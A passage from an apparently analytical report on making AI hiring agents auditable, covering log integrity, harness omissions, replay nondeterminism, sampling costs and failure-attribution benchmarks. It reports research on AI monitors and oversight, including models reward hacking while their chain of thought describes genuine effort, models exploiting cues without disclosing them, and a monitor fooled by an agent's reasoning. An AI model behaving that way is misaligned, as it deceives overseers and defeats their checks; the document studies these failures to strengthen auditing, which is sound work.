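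*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat, examines the 1993 change using meetings from Greenspan's chairmanship, from 1987 to 2006. They used software that sorts speech into topics according to which words occur together. A simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 would also pick up everything else that changed in those years, so they measured how much newer members' behaviour changed compared with that of experienced members. They assumed that newer members had more reputation to win or lose.

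The researchers found both a benefit and a harm. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests they prepared better. When it discussed interest rate policy, they joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured how much other members later took up the topics each member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so the researchers think the better preparation mattered more.

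That conclusion is less certain than the two effects, since a change in the conversation doesn't show that members chose interest rates any better. A recruiter with forty lists to approve also has less time to prepare than a central banker. But the meetings had been taped all along, and members changed their behaviour when they learned who would read the transcripts, so the effect of a recording rule probably depends heavily on who recruiters think will read their entries.

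### What practitioners report

For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues asked 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems how record-keeping had affected their organisations. Fifty-eight said it had changed the organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. One said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

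Chappidi and colleagues add other ways to appear compliant, such as adjusting the time of an entry, classifying events favourably or avoiding work that leaves a record. The list comes from their own analysis, and the survey didn't count how often any of these happens. The respondents came from an online panel, most had no more than five years' experience, and they described records of every kind. The survey is good evidence that evasion occurs in ordinary companies, but it can't show what share of records evasion affects.

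In one of the paper's examples, companies that wanted staff back in the office began counting how often each employee tapped a card at the door, so some employees tapped in and went home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. In the hiring pipeline, a recruiter who knows that the log shows which applications they opened can open all ten for a second each. If each application must then stay open for thirty seconds, the recruiter can do something else while it is open. Every entry in the log would be true, but the log would no longer be evidence that anyone had read the applications.

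### Keeping audits apart from training and appraisal

For models, the response with the best evidence is to keep auditors' findings out of training. Google's rule, quoted by thezvi, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google does use problems found by the monitors to repair its training environments so that shortcuts are no longer available. Its comparison run supports this policy.

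A rule against penalising an agent for what it writes in its records would slow correction. If the agent writes that it will skip applicants over 50, the quickest fix is to penalise that sentence. Under the rule, the provider would have to find out why the agent skips them and change that instead. An auditor would also need to see how the provider trained the agent, since a record without such sentences doesn't show whether the provider followed the rule.

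Separation may not be enough either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs in which a model learned to take shortcuts while its chain of thought described a genuine attempt at the problem. The runs used a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version and isn't aimed at admissions of cheating.

A bolder approach is to train models to disclose what influenced them. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to acknowledge when a cue in the question had influenced it, then rewarded it for following cues to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a cue without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model that had not received the first stage of training. The model trained to acknowledge cues did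 so 94% of the time, and the other model 10%. These figures imply that both models followed the cues in nearly every response, so the first stage made the record more accurate but did little to reduce the cheating. An auditor would welcome that result, but should also test whether such a model reports influences that did not affect its answer.

For people, the equivalent is to keep audit records out of performance reviews. Employers often do the opposite. Among Chappidi and colleagues' respondents, 47% said that records served to monitor or improve staff performance. The paper suggests policies to limit this but doesn't test whether they reduce evasion. Such policies would also make it harder to discipline a recruiter who approves every list without reading it.

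### Judging results, and using reasons only as leads

Prat's model supports judging experts by consequences, and Google's comparison run suggests the same for AI models, since the reasoning stayed informative when the penalty no longer depended on it. An auditor could therefore use the agent's reasoning to decide what to test in reruns, and count only the results of those reruns against the employer. This would weaken the incentive to write defensively but not remove it, because an employer would still prefer that nobody had a reason to investigate.

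An agent's recorded reasoning can persuade an auditor to overlook violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. By contrast, OpenAI had earlier found that monitors usually do better with the reasoning. The simulation is one comparison of unknown size, and the two models are closely related and may share blind spots. Still, an auditor could reasonably examine the actions first and write down a verdict before reading the agent's account of them.

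Preventing a recruiter's written reasons from being used against the employer would do the most harm in individual cases. An employer may lawfully reject applicant 31 for having little experience but not for being 58, and the shortlist looks the same either way. Rerunning the agent can show how it treats age, but not why the recruiter swapped two names. If that protection were absolute, an applicant might lose even with an open admission of discrimination in the file.

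### Later readers or fewer readers

Delaying publication didn't prevent conformity at the Federal Reserve, where newer committee members became more cautious in policy discussions even though the public would have to wait five years for the transcripts. Without a comparison with immediate publication, we can't tell how much the delay helped. For applicant 31, even a one-year delay could be too long, because the deadline for a complaint may have passed. Delay also does nothing to prevent conformity in a model's reasoning if the provider can use that reasoning in training the same evening.

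Restricting who can read the record is quicker for the applicant, since a regulator could read all of it immediately. It could also make recruiters more candid, as the committee's behaviour before 1993 suggests. But the public then has to trust those readers. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

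American administrative law restricts which reasons an agency can give later, not who can read its records. As Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges should review an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. A similar rule for hiring would stop an employer from giving a better reason once applicant 31 complains, but the recruiter could still write defensively from the start. Auditors would still need a second record that the recruiter didn't write, as they would for the rewritten vote in Brandes's test. If the recruiter writes that they read all ten applications, but the software's log shows that they opened four, the auditor knows to believe the log.

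## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

The software's log is better evidence than the recruiter's word only if the log is complete and unaltered. Somebody may have changed an entry after the complaint arrived, which is a failure of integrity, or the software may never have written the entry at all, which is a failure of completeness. Cryptography deals well with altered entries but does very little about entries that were never written.

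### A log of three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. A short hiring log might look like this, with invented four-character fingerprints.

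| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:07, agent opened application 31 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:58:00, agent saved a list without 31 | 7c1e | a930 |
| 3 | 11:20:00, recruiter approved the list | a930 | 52bf |

Suppose somebody changes the time in entry 1 to 10:32:07, so that the agent seems to have spent longer on the application. The new text has the fingerprint e08d, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, and the mismatch exposes the change.

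A careful forger would recalculate all the later fingerprints too, which takes a fraction of a second. A digital signature stops outsiders from doing this. The signer computes it from the text with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. *Auditable Agents* puts signatures at the top of its integrity scale, but the employer holds the key to its own log and can sign the rewritten version.

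To detect changes made by the employer, someone else has to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the log's last fingerprint. At 11:21 the software sends that fingerprint, 52bf, to a regulator or a public timestamping service. If the employer then rewrote the log, it would end in a different fingerprint. Without the checkpoint, the employer could also delete entry 3 and leave a valid chain of two entries. If the software sends a checkpoint only once a day, in the evening, the employer can rewrite that day's entries until then.

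Suppose the agent also searched for "project manager" at 10:45 and the software never logged it. Entry 2 contains the fingerprint of entry 1, every fingerprint matches, the signatures are valid, and the regulator's copy is 52bf. The auditor's checks give the same results as if the search had never happened.

More advanced designs have the same limit. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a scheme for auditors who don't trust whoever keeps the log. The keeper has to prove that a logged event is still there and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The scheme arranges the fingerprints in a tree, so checking one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 of them. But both proofs cover only events that were logged. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues,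 2026) defines a common internet architecture for registering signed statements. Each statement comes from a single issuer, so a registered hiring log would still be only the employer's account.

### What the agent's own software leaves out

An agent's harness, the program that runs its tools, usually also writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one harness a hash chain and made it keep false records. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

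A record can have gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. If the hiring agent asked to open applications 31, 58 and 112 together, such a harness might log only the later request for 112.

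Recorders can also fail. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that by default lets the agent continue when the recorder has an error. That is sensible for most software, but it means a decision can go ahead with part of its record missing. An employer can usually wait an hour for a shortlist, so a rule for hiring could require the pipeline to stop when recording fails.

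Dai and colleagues propose a second record that the harness can't write to. This ledger logs the messages between harness and model, as well as every process started and file changed on the computer. They compare the two records for events the harness omitted, which appear only in the ledger, and events it invented, which appear only in its own record. The comparison exposed all 28 false records. In a harder test, with the rules of comparison fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The best of three language models that read similar records without the ledger detected about half of the alterations.

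The runs were short coding tasks. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger contains only a code for whether the process succeeded. A harness could alter that output without the change appearing in the ledger. Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it, but the company that hosts the model may have its own copies of the messages. Dai and colleagues retrieved the host's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

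### "A person approves every external email"

A second record is most useful when the auditor has decided in advance what it has to settle. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period covered;
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each;
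- the rule for deciding.

"Our agent is safe" doesn't specify what an auditor should check. If the claim is instead that every action met a policy, the auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The records contradict the claim if they establish at least one violation. They support it only if there is evidence that they captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

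In Zhao's example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can check a narrower claim, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must first approve a grant, which is a recorded permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The agent, the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through each write a separate log.

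| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record what the agent sent |
| B | All three logs agree about one email, and approval came first | This email complied, but the claim depends on the others too |
| C | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway a delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | The claim is contradicted |
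| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from its account | The fourth is undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

These verdicts depend on logs that the agent didn't write. In state C, an auditor with only the agent's log would find a confirmation and might accept it as approval. In state E, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check, and only the gateway's log shows the fourth email.

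Zhao proves that no reliable rule can return "supported" from an agent's log alone when the claim is that every email the agent sent in a month complied. Even if every logged email complied, the agent may have sent another without approval and not logged it. The log and its signatures would be the same either way. Contradicting the claim is easier, since it takes only one violation and a complete log of grants.

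Zhao invented the records and hasn't tested the method on a real agent. The proofs assume that the other writers are accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. In the example, one firm runs all three systems, so a determined management could alter every log. At least one record or checkpoint should be kept outside the firm.

An employer's claim that "a recruiter reviews every shortlist" also has to be restated in a form that an auditor can check. It might become a claim that the recruiter opened all ten applications before approving each list from January to March. An auditor could determine whether this is true by comparing the approval log with the access log kept by a separate file-storage company. For applicant 31's vacancy, the access log records the recruiter opening only four of the ten applications. If that log is complete, this list alone contradicts the claim.

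### Who else could record the alternatives

An email has to pass through a gateway, but a comparison between two applicants can happen entirely inside the model.

Other systems can record some of the steps around the comparison. The file store can log which applications the agent opened, and the search service can log the search phrases and results. If the file store has no entry for applicant 58, the agent can't have weighed anything that appears only in 58's file. These logs are better for ruling out alternatives than for showing that the agent weighed them.

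The model's host could provide a second copy of the comparisons that the agent wrote down. An auditor could use this copy to check that the employer hasn't removed any of the 14 comparisons. The copy would confirm that the model wrote them, but not that they influenced the choice.

An employer could also require the agent to submit its set of alternatives to a separate service before saving a shortlist. The service would record the set and the time. Nobody could then add weak alternatives after a complaint, though the agent could still submit some beforehand to make its choice look better.

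If a model compares options without writing the comparison down, there is no independent record of it to check. A researcher with the exact weights and inputs could recreate the model's activations and look for the alternatives in them, as Anthropic's researchers did with "rabbit" and "habit", but this is far from routine. An auditor will therefore usually be unable to tell whether an agent considered anyone else, and a recording rule shouldn't ask employers to certify that it didn't. An outside log can support a narrower claim, such as that the agent never opened application 58.

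### Signed messages and replay in Audita

*Audita*, which Du and Chen designed for groups of AI agents and robots, makes deleted messages easier to trace. Each message carries its author's signature, the fingerprints of the messages it acts on, and its intended effect. Recipients sign receipts, and the system rejects any command that cites nothing. If somebody deletes the reading software's message about application 31, the agent's later message still cites it, so an auditor can see that a message is missing, who wrote it and what depended on it.

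After a harm, the audit software follows the citations backwards and discards any message whose effect never arrived. It then replays the incident without a suspected cause, and reports it as a cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin. Finally, it checks whether the message's author broke a duty registered before the incident. For example, if correcting the misread "two years" puts applicant 31 on the shortlist, the reading software helped cause the rejection. It is culpable only if it also had a registered duty to read every page.

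The guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun every component exactly.
- Participants influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

Du and Chen tested what happens when the second one fails. When they moved 31% of the coordination off the record, the method missed 15.7% of the responsibility but never assigned anyone too much. Even with all three in place, a dishonest participant with a valid key can make an innocent participant part of the cause. The method would then report the innocent participant as involved but not culpable.

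In one experiment, teams of language models solved school maths problems with faults planted in their work. Du and Chen calculated each method's error by adding up the differences between the responsibility it assigned and the true values. The error was 0.589 for a language model that read the log and picked a culprit, 0.223 for Shapley values, and 0.159 for Audita without access to the correct answers. On simulated factory accidents, Audita's error was zero. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while language models used as judges assigned blame every time. Forged entries didn't change Audita's verdicts, but the same forgeries in an unsigned log raised the error to 0.365.

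The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the "true" responsibility comes from the same definition that Audita uses, although separate code computed it. On the weakest model tested, Shapley values were more accurate (0.041 against 0.111). The time needed to search for causes also about doubles with each additional candidate, reaching a minute at 14. The most useful result for a recording rule is that Audita lost its advantage without replay. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the language-model judges.

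Du and Chen also prove a limit on what any auditor, human or software, can certify from the record alone. Their result covers tests for misconduct that use only what an agent wrote or failed to write and the messages it had received. Such a test is sound if it never flags an agent that followed its duties, and complete if it flags every wrong output that caused harm. If an agent can follow all its duties and still make an honest mistake, no test can be both, because a sound test must pass that mistake and a complete one must flag it. Catching such mistakes would take a test that can tell right answers from wrong ones, which amounts to doing the agent's job.

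In the hiring case, a record could establish that the agent received every page, followed its instructions and broke no rule, but not that applicant 112 was the better one.

### When a replay gives the same result

An auditor can replay a run without calling the model at all. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, record everything unpredictable that reaches an agent's program, such as model replies and tool results, and feed it back later. Twenty repetitions gave identical results, though the researchers simulated the model's replies. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for this kind of replay:

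- The task, code and settings are unchanged.
- The rest of the program always does the same thing with the same inputs.
- The recording contains every reply, input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- The software checks that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded result.

With a recording of the agent's output, an auditor can verify that the pipeline's ordinary software turned that output into the shortlist, even if the model is unpredictable. But the recording can't show how the agent would have responded to applicant 31's missing pages, because nobody sent them to the model. To find out, the auditor has to run the model again.

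Running a model again on the same prompt often gives different text, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. A difference like this can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

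Thinking Machines Lab sent one open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab made the model add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

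LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, software that serves open models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method that makes only selected requests repeatable, so a company could limit the overhead to hiring decisions. Du and Chen run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because they say simultaneous requests can prevent an exact replay even in these modes. An employer has to choose such a setup before the original run, since a decision made on a busy shared server may never replay exactly.

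With a hosted model, the employer controls neither the server nor the weights. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a host may change a model without changing its name. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore calls rerunning a hosted model "a new experiment, not a reproduction". *Causal Agent Replay* adds that some leading models don't accept a temperature setting, so it reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's hosted service with fixed random seeds and found differences at only a few token positions. But a difference at one position could change the tenth name on a shortlist, where applicants 31 and 112 are nearly tied.

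Hosted models therefore allow only statistical conclusions. Du and Chen run the original and the altered case n times each and report a cause only if the observed fall in risk exceeds the chosen margin by at least 2ε, where

ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

and α is the accepted chance of a false report. Suppose restoring the missing pages raises applicant 31's successes from 24 runs in 50 to 45. The risk of missing the shortlist falls by 42 percentage points. With α at 5%, 2ε is 41.9 points, so the result passes only if the margin is almost zero. With a margin of ten points, the same percentages would need 86 runs of each kind. The bound is cautious, and an ordinary significance test would accept a much smaller fall.

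An exact replay also lets the auditor check the record itself. If the stored inputs and weights reproduce the recorded text word for word, the employer probably hasn't edited the text or hidden an instruction that affected it. The replay would reproduce any model reply that the harness dropped. Du and Chen treat a mismatch as a finding in itself, but with a hosted model, a mismatch could just as well come from a busy server or a new version.

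### What to store for a rerun a year later

Replaying a decision takes more than a seed and the name of a model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed doesn't guarantee repetition, and recommends recording both the settings requested and those sent to the host. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that results also vary with the type and number of processors, the batch size and the numerical precision. These points and Mahale's requirements for replay give roughly this list of what to record for the hiring pipeline.

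| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| The 200 original files and the job description | The extracted fields may be wrong or incomplete |
| Every request to the model in full, with instructions and tool descriptions | One missing line can change the result |
| The model's weights, or a contract that obliges the host to keep that version | The same name may later refer to a different model |
| Settings, random numbers and token probabilities | An auditor needs them to separate chance from the effect of a change |
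| Serving software, processors, batch size and numerical precision | Each can affect rounding |
| Tool versions, tool results and a copy of the data the tools searched | A different search phrase needs the data as it was that day |
| What the recruiter saw and did | Nobody can rerun the recruiter |

The weights are the hardest item to secure. An employer that uses an open model can keep a copy, but one that rents a hosted model depends on the host to keep one. If the host retires the model, the employer still has the recorded replies, but nobody can test what the model would have done with the missing pages.

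The employer should replay a sample of decisions on the day it makes them, because a run that doesn't replay then won't replay a year later. The software should also never replace a missing version with a similar one. *NovaFabric* (2026), an earlier paper on Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, describes an "exact" mode that prevents such substitutions when the stored files or software environment are unavailable or don't match.

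Keeping all these records conflicts with deleting applicants' personal data. Audita seals only the messages' fingerprints and stores the encrypted messages separately. The employer can then destroy the key to applicant 31's file without breaking the chain, but nobody can rerun the decision afterwards.

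## Whether auditors can obtain, read and afford the records

Detailed records of the hiring pipeline take up little storage, but reading them takes far more time than most auditors have. Some of the most useful records belong to companies that are reluctant to share them.

### How much one vacancy produces

This rough estimate assumes that the reading software, the filter and the scoring model each write one entry per application they handle. It also assumes that the agent makes four searches, opens 24 applications and saves a list, and that the recruiter opens four applications and approves the list. That comes to 591 entries. The agent reads 32,000 tokens of instructions, scores, search results and applications, and writes 9,000.

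| Level of detail | What the employer keeps | Storage | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | one line of 100 bytes per applicant | 20 kB | 10 minutes |
| Step | 591 entries of 300 bytes | 180 kB | 100 minutes |
| Full text | the 591 entries, and all 41,000 tokens | 340 kB | 100 minutes, and 2 hours for the text |

The original applications add to this, but the employer already has them. The figure for the agent's text is plausible for a long run. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested language models on failed runs that averaged 156 steps, and reading one whole run used about 52,000 tokens.

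To replay a run exactly, the employer would have to store a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 9,000 points where the agent wrote a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, that makes 1.8 GB per vacancy, more than 5,000 times as much as everything in the table. Storing only the 20 most likely tokens at each point would cut this to about a megabyte but make the replay less exact. The full records for 500 vacancies would fit on one ordinary hard disk, so even storing them is affordable. But a person would need about 1,000 hours to read the agent's text from those 500 runs.

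### How many decisions to read

Auditors can save time by reading a random sample. If a share p of decisions is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 decisions if 1% are faulty and 2,995 if 0.1% are. If the agent's text takes two hours to read per decision, one person would need about 600 hours (fifteen working weeks) for the smaller sample and about 6,000 hours (more than three working years) for the larger one.

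The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every fault on sight. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 598 decisions instead of 299. There must also be plenty of decisions to sample. If an employer filled 100 posts and one run was faulty, the auditor would have to read 95 of the 100 runs for the same 95% chance of finding it.

Auditors can use software to choose which runs to read first. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers and sometimes gave up without reporting an error. The researchers' monitor measured how far the model's activations in each run differed from those in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a similar comparison of the text and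 50% for guessing. They also asked a language model, Mistral-24B, whether each run had succeeded. It labeled 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence was no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, because most of its alarms will be false when failures are rare. If 100 of 10,000 decisions are faulty, a monitor that flags half of the faulty ones and 10% of the rest will flag 1,040 decisions, of which 50 are faulty. An auditor who samples from these needs to read about 60 instead of 299, but won't see the 50 faulty decisions that the monitor missed. The better version of the monitor also needs the model's activations, which an employer that rents a hosted model usually can't get.

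None of this sampling is necessary for a complaint. Applicant 31 has already told the auditor which run to read.

### What recording costs a small firm

Few firms have published how much work it takes to start keeping records. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) followed a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles as it prepared for the EU's AI Act. Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that traces an AI system's model calls, in about 32 person-hours over two working days. They got stuck on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was close.

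The developers thought this was worth the effort, because they could now trace errors that customers had described only vaguely. They were much less keen on technical documentation. Diagrams of the system's architecture took about eight hours, and the developers saw negligible value in them beyond compliance. Firms may therefore keep better records if those records also help them fix their products.

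After the installation, the logs still identified only the client organisation, not the individual user. In the hiring pipeline, such a log would show that somebody at the employer approved the list, but not which recruiter. The Act doesn't require that name for hiring, so a hiring firm could legally leave it out. Identifying individual users would mean changing how they log in and what the system records about them, which could conflict with their privacy.

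The 32 hours are probably a minimum, because they don't include maintenance or any work to record alternatives and people's reasons, and because one of the researchers was the firm's own AI governance officer. The added running time is less of a worry, since the firewall described earlier added only 8.3 milliseconds per tool call.

### Using language models to find the fault

A language model can read 41,000 tokens in well under two hours, so auditors will want to use one. Researchers test how well a model reads such records by giving it the log of a failed run and asking which agent made the decisive error, and at which step. The decisive error usually means the earliest one that led to the failure.

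*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When, built from 184 logs of agents working in groups. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best early accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for naming the step.

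Later methods do better partly because they reorganise the log before a model reads it. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one model maps the run, showing what each agent received and produced and where a later step reused flawed work. A second model follows the links backwards from the failure and checks each against the original log. On the short logs, Claude Opus 5 found the right step 46.4% of the time from the raw text and 55.2% with the full method. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text, raised the figure from 20.6% to 48.4%.

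Luo and colleagues also work backwards from the result. Their software follows handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in different steps. The model then receives those steps in detail and only a brief overview of the rest.

Long runs remain difficult to audit. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end.

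| Test | Source | Right agent or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all logs | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all logs, with the correct answer to the task supplied | Luo and colleagues | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When, short logs | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, long logs | Bakish and colleagues | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| LongRCA | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
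| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports some higher results on the long Who&When logs from simply prompting recent models. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 named the right step in 39.3%. But there are only 28 long logs, so these percentages represent 23 and 11 correct answers, and one more or one fewer would change either percentage by about 3.6 points.

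Models rarely find the right step when given a long log in one piece. On LongRCA, the models that Luo and colleagues tested this way found it in 1.1% to 1.4% of runs. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports a similar contrast on another set of long runs, with 2% to 4% for a model that judged the raw log and 28% to 31% after structured analysis. Better methods can also use fewer tokens. Luo and colleagues' method used about 22,000 per run, less than half of what reading the whole log took. A rule that requires records to link steps would therefore help whoever reads the log, as well as making more questions answerable.

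The scores still depend on which failures are tested and how researchers label them. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that software trained on labelled failures found 90.9% of the errors researchers had planted but only 27.1% of those in a set of natural failures. A vendor that advertises a log reader should therefore say which kind of failure it was tested on. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything, because of how researchers had labelled the failures. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs, they found only 66 with a step that had made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent had just stopped too early.

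Experts also disagree about what counts as the decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three screened experts who labelled 289 logs independently differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. In applicant 31's case, one auditor might blame the software that read one page of three, and another might blame the recruiter who approved the list without opening the application. Models did better when the study accepted several answers as valid.

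These tests use the hardest kind of question, "what went wrong?", on runs already known to have failed. An auditor of the hiring pipeline often has to work out first whether anything went wrong. But many audit questions are much narrower. For example, a simple search of the 591 entries would show whether the recruiter opened application 31. If a rule lists the audit questions in advance, employers can record the answers in searchable fields, and auditors need the full text only for the remaining questions.

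### How well people read agents' logs

More detail on the screen doesn't necessarily help people catch mistakes. The 2026 paper *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when the display listed every step with summaries in between. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change, so an employer could easily mistake their confidence for better oversight.

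*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment that compared a coding tool's ordinary log with a visual version of the same information. Participants answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten real runs, and they were more accurate and faster with the visual version. But participants knew from the questions what to look for, and a recruiter glancing over a shortlist wouldn't have that guidance.

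Without such a prompt, people may not look closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who worked with a programming agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full reviews. Auditors have more time than developers but know less about the system, so they would probably do best with a short list of specific questions and a way to search for answers.

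### Records held by four companies

The estimates so far assume that one organisation has all the records. In practice, the employer might buy the hiring software from a provider that rents a language model from an AI company and keeps the applications with a storage company.

| Company | What it probably holds |
|---|---|
| Employer | job description, recruiter's changes and approval |
| Hiring-software provider | extracted fields, removals, scores, the agent's instructions and tool calls |
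| AI company that hosts the model | requests and replies, raw chain of thought, exact model version |
| Storage company | which files each user opened, and when |

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, by the independent researcher Oleg Solozobov, explains why such records are hard to merge. The logs use different formats, and nothing in them identifies which entries belong to the same decision. The reason an agent had permission to act may exist only in instructions that the software discards when the task ends. Solozobov proposes a tracing protocol in which every component would record the task it received, the rules it checked and the tasks it passed on, with identifiers that link these entries.

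For the hiring pipeline, the first step would be to give the run a number that all four companies write into their logs. This is easy to arrange in a contract before the vacancy opens and nearly impossible afterwards. But Solozobov points out that a customer can't force an AI company to record anything about its model's internal workings. His analysis is theoretical, and nobody has tested the proposed links on a real system.

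EU law gives the hiring-software provider only limited help with this. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on data protection, lists what the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to tell the firms that build on them. The list includes the model's intended tasks, architecture and types of training data, but not logs of individual requests or the reasoning behind a reply. The provider would have to negotiate for those, and a small firm has little bargaining power.

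### Why AI companies withhold reasoning

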